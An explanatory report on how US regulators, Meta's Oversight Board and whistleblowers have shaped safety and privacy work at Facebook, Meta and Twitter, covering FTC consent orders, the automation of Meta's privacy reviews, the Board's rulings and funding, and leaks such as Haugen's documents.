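The FTC also put pressure on the agencies that buy ads for brands. In June 2025 it agreed to let Omnicom acquire Interpublic for $13.5 billion, which would combine the third- and fourth-largest media buyers in the United States. The ten-year consent order bars Omnicom from steering clients' money toward or away from a publisher because of its political or ideological viewpoints, and from using lists that exclude publishers on those grounds. Clients can still choose where their ads appear, and Omnicom can apply an exclusion list that a client designs on its own initiative.

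Ferguson argued that collusion would be easier with fewer agencies, and that the industry had a history of it. His examples of coordinated efforts to divert ad money included the 2020 Facebook boycott and the 2022 advertiser departures from Twitter, for which he cited news coverage. He took no position on whether GARM had broken antitrust law. He described the ban as limited to collusion and ready-made exclusion lists, but according to the FTC's summary of the terms, it also covers decisions Omnicom makes "unilaterally".

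The final order, approved that September, added a compliance monitor and appears to go further. MediaPost reports that it covers opinions about the "veracity of news reporting", including whether to call something misinformation. An Omnicom media buyer who thinks a site publishes false election stories may therefore have to wait for a client to raise the problem.

The FTC then pursued the other large agencies. In April 2026 Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled accusations that they had agreed on a shared "brand safety floor", a minimum standard that kept ads off sites with disfavored content. They didn't admit wrongdoing. According to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*, the FTC argued in its complaint that the agencies would otherwise have competed to offer clients cheaper and better safety tools. This is a familiar kind of antitrust argument, but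 critics respond that advertisers and their agents have a free-speech right to decide where ads run. In June Havas became the last of the six big agency groups to settle, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026).

These actions can't explain the safety cuts of 2022 and 2023, which came before the House report and the closure of GARM. But they make another broad boycott harder to organize. Procter & Gamble has the staff to decide for itself which channels are acceptable, but a smaller company that relies on its agency's judgment may not realize it has a decision to make.

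## What did the FTC's 2019 order make Facebook keep?

The privacy order that the FTC announced in July 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, forced Facebook to do privacy work but left other kinds of safety work to the company's discretion. The order binds Facebook until at least 2040, whereas the brands that boycotted the company in July 2020 were free to return in August.

### How Cambridge Analytica got the data

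Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy whose clients included Trump's 2016 campaign. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* explains that the firm got its data from a researcher whom Facebook had allowed to run a personality quiz app on its service. Facebook let apps like this collect information about the friends of the people who installed them. The quiz harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, and Cambridge Analytica bought the data to target political ads.

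Facebook was already under an FTC order from 2012, which settled charges that it had disregarded users' privacy settings when it shared their data. The 2012 order barred the company from misleading users about their control over their information and required a privacy program with an independent auditor. But even if a user let only her friends see her profile, an app that one of them installed could still collect parts of it. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by misrepresenting users' control over their data and what third parties could get, and by failing to run an adequate privacy program. These charges covered Facebook's general practice, and Cambridge Analytica was the most notorious result of that practice. Facebook settled without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

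### What the order requires

Facebook paid $5 billion, which the Department of Justice called the largest civil penalty ever awarded in an FTC enforcement action. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* contains the company's lasting obligations. The agency issued it in April 2020, after a judge approved the settlement.

Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. If Instagram planned to let teenagers share their location with friends, for example, Facebook would have to assess the risk to their data, the safeguards, and whether the app gives users enough notice. Because the feature is for minors, Facebook would also have to write a fuller report listing any safeguards it knew about but decided not to use, and why it rejected each one. The compliance officers send these reports to the chief executive and an outside assessor every quarter,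 and the FTC can ask for copies.

The order gives strong job protection to very few people. Facebook must appoint one or more compliance officers, including its chief privacy officer for product. It can't remove a compliance officer without a majority vote of its board's privacy committee, which is made up only of independent directors. Removing a committee member for good-faith privacy work takes two-thirds of shareholder votes, more than Zuckerberg controls, as the FTC's majority pointed out in its 2019 statement. Shareholders can still remove a member for other reasons, as long as those reasons aren't a pretext.

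Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program meets the order's terms, and once a year that the company is complying with the whole order. According to the FTC's 2019 announcement, they are personally liable for false certifications. But Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, on certifications from his staff and on summary reports, so he can certify honestly without reading any product reviews.

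The assessor is a better check, because the order bars it from basing its findings mainly on what management tells it. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the FTC and the privacy committee must approve the choice. The assessor examines the program every two years and meets the committee each quarter, with managers absent for part of the meeting. Facebook must also tell the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users.

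These duties last 20 years. The 20-year period restarts if the government files a new court complaint alleging a violation, unless the complaint fails.

The order sets no minimum for privacy staff or spending, and it doesn't require any content moderation. It uses the word "integrity" many times, but defines it as protecting information from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification. Facebook's integrity teams did a different job, which the order didn't protect. Facebook could break up Civic Integrity in December 2020 without asking anyone outside the company, but it would have needed the privacy committee's vote to remove its chief privacy officer for product that month.

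### The commissioners' disagreement

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that the violations resulted directly from Facebook's advertising business, which makes money by watching what users do. He said Cambridge Analytica had profiled and targeted people much as Facebook did, but on a smaller scale. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court. According to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*, she thought the deal wouldn't restrict how Facebook collected or used data. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked.

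Both also objected that no individual was held liable. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. Chopra called this a "gift of immunity", as quoted in *How Facebook's $5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance*.

The majority replied that the settlement went beyond what the FTC could expect to win at trial. That is plausible for the board committee, since a judge would probably have hesitated to redesign a company's board. But the dissenters were right that the order would not change the advertising business. For example, Facebook may still collect teenagers' locations once it has documented the risks of doing so.

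### Privacy staff and the move to software

Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) claimed that the agreement had already changed how the company built products. By January 2025 Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people working mainly on it. That was far fewer than the 40,000 people it said in 2021 were working on safety and security. The privacy hiring can't all be attributed to the FTC order, because European privacy law, which took effect in 2018, also requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data.

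Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that software would soon handle up to 90 percent of Meta's risk assessments. People had previously done almost all of them, and a product team couldn't launch without their approval. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire, usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them, and then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person reviews the product only in some cases, such as when it raises new risks or the team asks for help.

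Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for new and complex issues, and auditing the software's decisions. This fits the 90 percent figure if most product changes are trivial. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and integrity. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that product teams aren't privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". He left before the new system existed, so his evidence is about how product teams behave, not how well the software works. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could remove duplicated effort if people kept checking it.

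In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had laid off more than 100 people in its risk review organization. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff that more automated reviews meant the company needed fewer people in some roles. He had announced the shift to automation that March. The order names and protects only his job, so the reviewers had no such protection.

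These changes don't obviously break the order. It requires a privacy review before each launch but doesn't specify that a person must conduct it. The section on monitoring outside app developers calls for "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", so the FTC did specify manual work where it wanted it. The order also requires Facebook to update its privacy program when more efficient technology becomes available. Meta might still violate the order if the software missed serious risks, because the assessor has to judge whether the safeguards are effective.

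The same automation covered both the work the order required and the work Meta did voluntarily, so legal backing didn't save the human privacy reviewers. The order still required Meta to keep the privacy questions in its questionnaire, but not the ones about false rumors. The rules were stricter in Europe, and Allyn and Bond found that Meta planned to leave decisions about EU products and user data with its Irish headquarters.

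### The fight over changing the order

The assessor gave the FTC an outside report on the program's gaps, which no voluntary integrity team had done. In May 2023 the agency cited the assessor's findings when it proposed to tighten the order. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about their control over whom their children could contact on Messenger Kids, and of misrepresenting how much private data app developers received, as The Record reported. Meta denied misleading parents.

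The FTC wanted to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to expand limits on facial recognition. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no weaknesses. The assessor could then have blocked product launches across the company, a power that no trust-and-safety team described so far has had.

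Meta has mostly disputed the FTC's authority to make the changes. The 2020 settlement consisted of a five-page court order with the much longer FTC order attached. If the attachment is the FTC's own order rather than part of the court's, the agency can reopen it through its own process. Judge Timothy Kelly accepted that reading in November 2023 and ruled that he had no jurisdiction. In May 2025 an appeals court reversed him. Judge Randolph concluded in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025) that the attachment was part of the court's order, and the court sent the case back for Kelly to consider Meta's arguments.

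In a separate case, Meta sued the FTC, arguing that the Constitution doesn't allow the agency to act as both investigator and judge. Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the FTC's proceeding in March 2024, and an appeals court then declined to delay it, according to KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*. In January 2025 the commission rejected Meta's objections to its power to change consent orders. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman later that month, agreed with the decision but not with all of its reasoning (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

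In April 2026, after the change of administration, the government was still defending the FTC's right to reopen the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Yuan and Swift (2026) wrote in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the outcome could include a ban on using minors' data to train AI. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington on 12 November that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement. More than three years after the FTC proposed the new restrictions, Meta was still contesting the agency's right to impose them. The original order remains in force, but a regulator that needs years to update it may struggle to keep up with changes such as automated reviews.

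A state court has since imposed a much larger penalty over the same scandal. New Mexico had accused Meta of misleading people about both privacy and its handling of hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws, and in October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. Meta plans to appeal, and its shares were up 2 percent after the announcement. A verdict like this makes it expensive to promise good moderation and not deliver it, but a company could also reduce that risk by promising less.

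A later settlement extended the model of the FTC order beyond privacy. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) describes an August agreement that included about $459 million for Cambridge Analytica claims and requires a ten-year youth safety program with an outside auditor.

### Twitter's order under Musk

Twitter accepted a similar order in May 2022 and paid $150 million. The FTC alleged that Twitter had violated a 2011 order by collecting phone numbers and email addresses for account security and using them to target ads. The agency had made a similar allegation about Facebook's use of phone numbers. The 2022 order required Twitter to maintain a privacy and security program, review new products for privacy risks and submit to independent assessments.

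Musk bought Twitter five months later. On 10 November 2022, within a week of the mass layoffs, its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers might have to certify their own compliance. The FTC said it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern" and began asking whether the company still had enough staff to meet the order's terms.

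The order did help some of the remaining staff. That December Musk wanted to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's internal records for the stories known as the Twitter Files. FTC chair Lina Khan later told Congress that security employees kept the writers from using the systems directly and looked up material for them instead. Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked, but her account came from an investigation in which the FTC questioned former employees under oath.

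In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end or change its FTC order and to block the agency from questioning Musk. A magistrate judge refused that November. Musk faced no comparable legal obstacle in the United States when he cut Twitter's moderators, because the order protected users' data and left him free to set the rules on what they could post.

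## Did Meta's Oversight Board make outside pressure permanent?

Reporters, advertisers and senators eventually lose interest, but in November 2018 Zuckerberg proposed something longer lasting, an independent body to which users could appeal Facebook's moderation decisions. Fortune (2025) describes it as a response to mounting domestic criticism. The Oversight Board began work in 2020. It can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays up, but it can't make Meta change a rule, hire a moderator or keep funding the Board.

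### Who appoints the members, and who pays them

Facebook chose the Board's first co-chairs, then chose the other original members jointly with them. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), a committee of the Board now selects candidates, and trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

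Meta funds the Board through a Delaware trust. Most private trusts hold money for named people, but Delaware also allows trusts that serve a purpose, and Business Law Today (2019) explains how freely founders can tailor them. Facebook said in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) that the trust would handle payroll and review the Board's annual budget. Meta can't take back what it has paid in. If the trustees ask for more, Meta can refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion", according to the Oversight Board's trust agreement (2026).

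Meta also appoints the trustees, and it can tell one to resign without giving a reason during the last six months of a term or the first twelve months of a renewed term. The twelve-month window appears to have been six months until an amendment in December 2025. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta can now dismiss a reappointed trustee during half of the term. The FTC order gives Facebook's chief privacy officer for product better protection, since only a committee of independent directors can approve that person's removal. But the trustees don't decide cases, so Meta couldn't change a ruling by replacing them.

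### What binds Meta

Users who lose an appeal to Meta have 15 days to take the case to the Board. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta can also refer cases. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, drafts a decision for the whole Board to review. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give Meta seven days to carry out the ruling, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it has the capacity to act on them.

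A ruling on one post affects very few users by itself. The Board can reach more through the recommendations it attaches to rulings and through advisory opinions on policy questions that Meta submits. Meta must respond to both publicly within 60 days, but neither is binding.

WhatsApp, Messenger and Marketplace are outside the Board's remit. So is the software that ranks the feed, though the Board can make recommendations about it. For example, nobody could have appealed to the Board when Zuckerberg kept the boost for widely reshared posts in 2020.

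### The Trump case

During the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook removed two posts in which Trump told the rioters to go home but also praised them and repeated his claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook blocked him from posting for 24 hours, and the next day made the suspension indefinite. On 21 January, the day after Joe Biden took office, it referred the case to the Board and asked for advice on how to handle suspensions of political leaders.

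The Board sent Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two others only in part. The Board had asked, for instance, how the News Feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The bylaws let Meta withhold information that it decides the Board doesn't reasonably need, so the Board couldn't force it to answer.

On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension but not its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to review the matter and choose a penalty that its rules allowed. The Board declined to choose one itself, and accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and passing the case to the Board.

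Facebook responded on 4 June by suspending Trump for two years, counted from 7 January, and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures who break its rules during unrest. It said it would carry out 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full. It accepted only part of a more uncomfortable one, a comprehensive review of Facebook's contribution to the false claim that the election was stolen. Meta restored Trump's accounts in early 2023.

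The ruling made Facebook put in writing a penalty it had been improvising. Facebook still chose the two-year suspension itself, and referring the case had given it four months when it could tell both Trump's supporters and his critics to wait for the Board.

The Board had also asked about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook enforced its rules against them. Facebook replied that cross-check applied to a small number of decisions. The Board learned the system's scale in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that it covered millions of users. Later that month Facebook asked the Board for an advisory opinion on it. The Board accepted the request in October, and complained that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming.

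### How much of its advice does Meta take?

By July 2022, users had sent the Oversight Board more than a million appeals, and it had issued 25 binding decisions, according to its announcement of new funding that month. It issued more than 50 decisions in 2023 alone and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90 percent of those. That rate is a poor measure of how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picks difficult cases and, since 2023, has also issued short "summary decisions" in cases where Meta has already admitted the mistake.

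The Board's recommendations are a better measure of its influence, but they are harder to count. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74 percent of them "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* uses a similar figure, saying that Meta has implemented 75 percent. This overstates Meta's compliance, because the Board's percentage includes unfinished work and things that Meta says it was already doing. The remaining 26 percent, or about 80 recommendations, includes those that Meta declined or reframed.

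The Board did this count itself. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the co-chairs say their method requires Meta to prove that it implemented a recommendation. That makes the count more reliable than a company's description of its own progress, but the proof can't cover the part of the 74 percent that rests on Meta's reports of existing work. The Board also has a reason to appear effective, since Meta uses reports on its performance to decide on future funding.

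Meta keeps a separate count. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports for the company that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The appendix from Meta gives the current status of 89 of them:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
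| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta had completed half of the appendix's recommendations on transparency but only one in seven of those on policy, probably because publishing more information is easier than changing a rule. The appendix presumably leaves out most of the recommendations that Meta had dealt with in earlier years, so these aren't lifetime rates.

Some of the completed work matters to users. Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the Board recommended it. Turner also reports that Meta now notifies nearly everyone whose post it restricts after a government complains that the post broke local law. Those users at least know that a government was involved. These changes don't cost Meta much, and it might have made some of them without the Board, particularly the AI labels, which other platforms were adopting around the same time.

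### January 2025

Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 without asking the Board first, though the changes were important enough to warrant an advisory opinion. The Board's first statement still welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, was more critical in an interview that Fortune covered, saying Meta appeared to be giving in to political pressure.

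The Board took a harder line in April, when it published its first decisions addressing the new rules. It rebuked Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. It told Meta to study the effects on human rights and report on them every six months. It also asked for evidence on whether Community Notes, which replaced fact-checking with corrections that users write and rate, was working.

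In the same group of decisions, the Board ordered Meta to remove three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain, but a majority agreed with Meta that two videos about transgender people in the United States should stay up. The charter requires members to pay particular attention to freedom of expression when they review a removal, so the Board was unlikely to defend every rule that Meta dropped. It objected mainly to how Meta had decided on the changes.

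Meta didn't bring back American fact-checkers, but later in 2025 it asked the Board which factors to weigh in taking Community Notes to other countries, according to Turner. Meta was therefore already assuming that there would be an international rollout. The Board published its opinion in March 2026. According to finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), the opinion suggests that the notes aren't an effective substitute for fact-checking. By September Meta was planning to test them in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw benefits for free expression in this plan but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Meta* (2026).

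A test in 16 countries is more careful than the sudden change in the United States, and the Board may deserve some credit for that. Meta also had other reasons to be careful abroad, where governments have more power to regulate how it handles false content. But Meta continued with the policy itself, which the Board had criticized twice.

In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of an Instagram account for the "No Kings" protests against Trump, and about Brazil's elections (Oversight Board (2026)). Meta had removed content linked to the protest movement and blamed technical glitches, according to Combs (2026). Facebook gave the same explanation when the Castile video disappeared in 2016. The Board can now criticize that explanation publicly, and Meta will probably be asked about it in the next round of questions. But the statement isn't a ruling and doesn't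 oblige Meta to do anything.

### Money and staff up to late 2026

Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. The total is about 2 percent of the $13 billion Facebook said it had spent on safety and security by 2021. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA.

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Unnamed sources said Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts. They also said that staff expected another round of layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) linked the report to Meta's wider cuts to moderation. A large cut is hard to reconcile with the promise of at least $30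 million a year, unless the Board had been getting much more.

Eight weeks later the Board announced new funding to keep it running through 2028. Co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would also keep referring difficult cases and responding to recommendations. He didn't give the amount, which CNA reported as $13 million. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. To last through 2028, the Board will also need the money already in the trust, and perhaps a smaller staff.

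The Board's remit has grown while its funding has become less certain. In the second half of 2025, it took its first case about Meta disabling an account rather than removing a post. The trust can also pay for oversight of other companies' platforms, and Platformer reported that one option under discussion was a new body that would do this without Meta. Carozza wants to share the Board's lessons with AI developers. Another company would have to volunteer for this kind of scrutiny, as Facebook did, and he acknowledges that none has yet.

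### Does the Board restrain Meta or protect it from regulation?

People who think the Board restrains Meta can point to the Trump case, the binding rulings, the public answers Meta has to give and the Board's survival. Musk dissolved Twitter's advisory council in December 2022, but to dissolve the Board, Meta would have to get past a trust, contracts and a charter that it can't amend without the Board's agreement. Even members who wrote harsh decisions have kept their seats.

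Critics see the Board as a way to head off regulation. Meta can say it already has independent oversight, while the Board spends most of its time on individual posts rather than the ranking software or the advertising business. Meta does promote it this way. Turner's report calls the Board an "industry-leading model" that regulators and policymakers are increasingly looking to.

Facebook may have hoped the Board would protect it from legislation, but there isn't much sign that it did. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, two years after the Board began work, and the Board's trust later helped pay for Appeals Centre Europe, a new body that settles users' disputes under that law. Congress has passed little regulation of content moderation since 2020, but it hadn't passed much before then either.

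The evidence that the Board restrains Meta is strongest on decisions that are easy for Meta to follow. Meta restores or removes the posts it is told to, and it explains itself better than it did in 2016. When the Board and Meta's leadership disagreed, as they did over fact-checking, Meta listened but went ahead with its own plan. Dawn reported in December 2025 that the Board admitted to frustrations after five years. A frustrated advertiser or regulator could at least threaten to take Meta's money, but the Board depends on Meta for its funding.

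## What have former staff achieved as whistleblowers and through their own organizations?

Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in May 2021, gave The Wall Street Journal its documents on cross-check. She is the best known of several former Facebook and Twitter employees who have gone public with evidence that their employer neglected safety. Other former staff have set up organizations for trust-and-safety workers.

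The table compares the main disclosures. Its last column lists what happened within about a year, though the disclosure didn't necessarily cause it.

| Person | Date | Role | Evidence | Channel | Company's reply | What changed within about a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophie Zhang | September 2020, April 2021 | Facebook data scientist | Memo and records on political manipulation in 25 countries | Internal post that leaked to BuzzFeed News; later the Guardian | Disagreed with her account of its priorities | Facebook removed a network tied to Azerbaijan's ruling party |
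| Frances Haugen | September–October 2021 | Facebook product manager, Civic Integrity | More than 1,300 documents | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress, press | Said reporters had misrepresented its research | Facebook paused Instagram Kids and restricted staff access to research; states began investigating |
| Peiter Zatko | August 2022 | Twitter's head of security | Complaint of about 80 pages, with exhibits | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Congress, press | Called it a "false narrative" from someone it had fired for poor performance | Musk cited it while trying to cancel his purchase of Twitter |
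| Arturo Béjar | November 2023 | Former Facebook engineering director, later an Instagram consultant | Survey of Instagram users; emails to executives | Press, Senate | Pointed to more than 30 tools for teenagers and parents | Meta tightened messaging defaults for teenagers and launched Teen Accounts |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | March–April 2025 | Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017 | Memoir; documents on Facebook's plans for China | Book, SEC, Senate | Called the book false and defamatory | No clear change at Meta |
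| Jason Sattizahn, Cayce Savage and four other researchers | September 2025 | Meta researchers, mostly on virtual reality (VR) | Sworn declarations; thousands of pages of documents | Congress, press | Called it a "predetermined and false narrative" | Senate hearing; Sattizahn testified against Meta in New Mexico |
| Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge | July 2026 | Two of those six researchers, until then anonymous | Lawyers' account of their dismissals | Senate | Blamed a reorganization, their lawyers say | Too early to judge |

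American politicians were most interested in evidence about American children, and Zhang's evidence was about politics abroad. Facebook took almost a year to remove the fake accounts she had found boosting the president of Honduras, and longer to remove the Azerbaijani network. She turned down about $64,000 in severance because the agreement would have stopped her from criticizing the company.

Zatko made his complaint while Musk was trying to cancel his purchase of Twitter. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees could get into its live systems, and that the company had never complied with its 2011 FTC order. A Delaware judge let Musk add the allegations to his case, but Musk bought the company before the trial, so the court never decided whether they were true.

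Senators responded to Béjar more quickly than Congress as a whole did. At his hearing, they committed to voting on child safety bills before the end of 2023, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024, but the House did not pass it.

### Why whistleblowers go to the SEC

Federal law protects American employees who report certain violations, such as misleading investors, but no general federal law protects them just for revealing that a product is harmful. Haugen's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid therefore filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, which regulates public companies, arguing that Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research. Zatko and Wynn-Williams also complained to the SEC.

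Wynn-Williams also wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. When Meta fired her in 2017, she had signed a severance agreement not to disparage the company. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that barred her from promoting the book. Gulf News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* describes the lawsuit she filed in June 2026 to cancel the order and the agreement. She says Meta wants $50,000 each time she breaks the agreement. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell books and that her memoir was "riddled with false claims".

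According to Truthout's *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation*, Wynn-Williams says she signed because she needed health insurance and was waiting for Meta to repay hundreds of thousands of dollars in executives' travel costs. The order didn't stop her book from becoming a bestseller or prevent her from testifying to the Senate in April 2025. But Cooper (2026), in *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*, reports that she claims Meta is making an example of her. A $50,000 penalty might deter someone without a bestseller.

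### What Haugen's documents showed

Gizmodo lists research reports, proposals, presentations and employees' conversations among the documents Haugen copied. The best-known ones came from Instagram's research on teenagers. Researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The underlying figure covered only teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32 percent of whom said Instagram made them feel worse.

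Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems the survey asked about, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Body image was the exception. Both sides relied on what teenagers thought Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of what it actually did.

Facebook had been telling the public that its software found about 97 percent of the hate speech the company removed before any user complained about it. In other documents, staff estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of all the hate speech on the service. Both numbers can be right, because the public one covers only the hate speech that Facebook removed. Staff had also written that 87 percent of the company's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, though North America had only about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook answered that this figure left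 out its fact-checking partners, most of whom worked elsewhere.

In some cases Facebook had already fixed the problem. Its ranking software used to count an "angry" reaction as five likes, and staff found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. By late 2020 the company had cut the weight to zero. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* retells this case and reports a former integrity worker's concern about how journalists were covering the documents. Its author admits that the coverage, including his own, had been naive about the role of employees' internal posts. New America's *Meta's Missteps* says that many of the documents are conversations on Workplace, Facebook's internal message board. A post there can prove that an engineer raised a problem, but not that the engineer was right or that Zuckerberg read the post.

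### What followed Haugen's leak

On 27 September 2021, two weeks after the Journal's first story, Facebook paused plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In December it announced new parental controls, the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the Senate. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation in November, and many states later sued Meta over harm to young users. The two senators who led Haugen's hearing, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later.

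Facebook also tried to make the issue more partisan. Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback* reports that Facebook's Washington team started calling lawmakers and advocacy groups the day after Haugen went public. The team told people on the right that she was trying to help Democrats. Within hours, several conservative news outlets published stories calling her a Democratic activist.

The leak affected product plans and the law more than the size of the safety teams. It didn't lead to a hiring target like the one in 2017, and a year later Meta began its first mass layoffs.

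### How Meta restricted its research

Haugen could copy so much because Facebook let employees read much of one another's work. In October 2021 the company told staff that it would restrict who could see Workplace discussions on platform safety and elections. Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups* quotes the company as saying that leaks hurt the "effectiveness, efficiency, and morale" of the teams. The Independent reported that the engineering director who announced the change complained of "Integrity-related leaks" and said outsiders often took them out of context.

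The next month The Verge described a new system that gave integrity staff automatic access to the private groups and kept others out. Several employees pointed out that it wouldn't have stopped Haugen, who was on the integrity staff. Managers also told some researchers to separate their opinions from what their data could support, and to get more approvals before starting projects. The Verge concluded, in a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *After a flood of leaks, the company formerly known as Facebook* (2021), that the leak hadn't yet led to meaningful changes in Meta's products but had already had a lasting effect on its research and integrity divisions.

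The VR researchers say the restrictions went further. Silberling (2025), in *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, reports that they told Congress Meta changed its rules for research on subjects such as children, race and harassment six weeks after Haugen's leak. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told senators that lawyers reviewed such research at every stage. He said they rejected whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that with rare exceptions they edited the results in every report he published after the leak. He says that when one of his studies found that VR caused some users emotional and psychological harm, a lawyer told him to remove all survey questions about emotion and well-being, and that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

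Meta denied that its lawyers edit results and said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Sattizahn answered that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies. He had claimed that Meta's lawyers distorted its research, not that Meta did none.

Involving a lawyer can also help keep research out of court, because legal advice is normally confidential unless a client uses it to commit a crime or fraud. In late 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court applied that exception to Meta. She found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes the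 company's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

In January 2026 another judge, in a federal court in California, sided with Meta and decided that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026). In July the District's appeals court let Williams's ruling stand. But it decided only that she hadn't made a "clear and indisputable error", which is hard for Meta to prove, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) summary of the decision.

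### Do leaks make companies study harm less?

Meta doesn't appear to have stopped studying harm after the leak. Farooq was still leading integrity research across Meta's main apps in December 2022 (Farooq, 2022, *I’m a researcher*), and Meta hired DeFriez and Sevedge as researchers that year. We don't know whether Meta did fewer studies than it would have without the leak.

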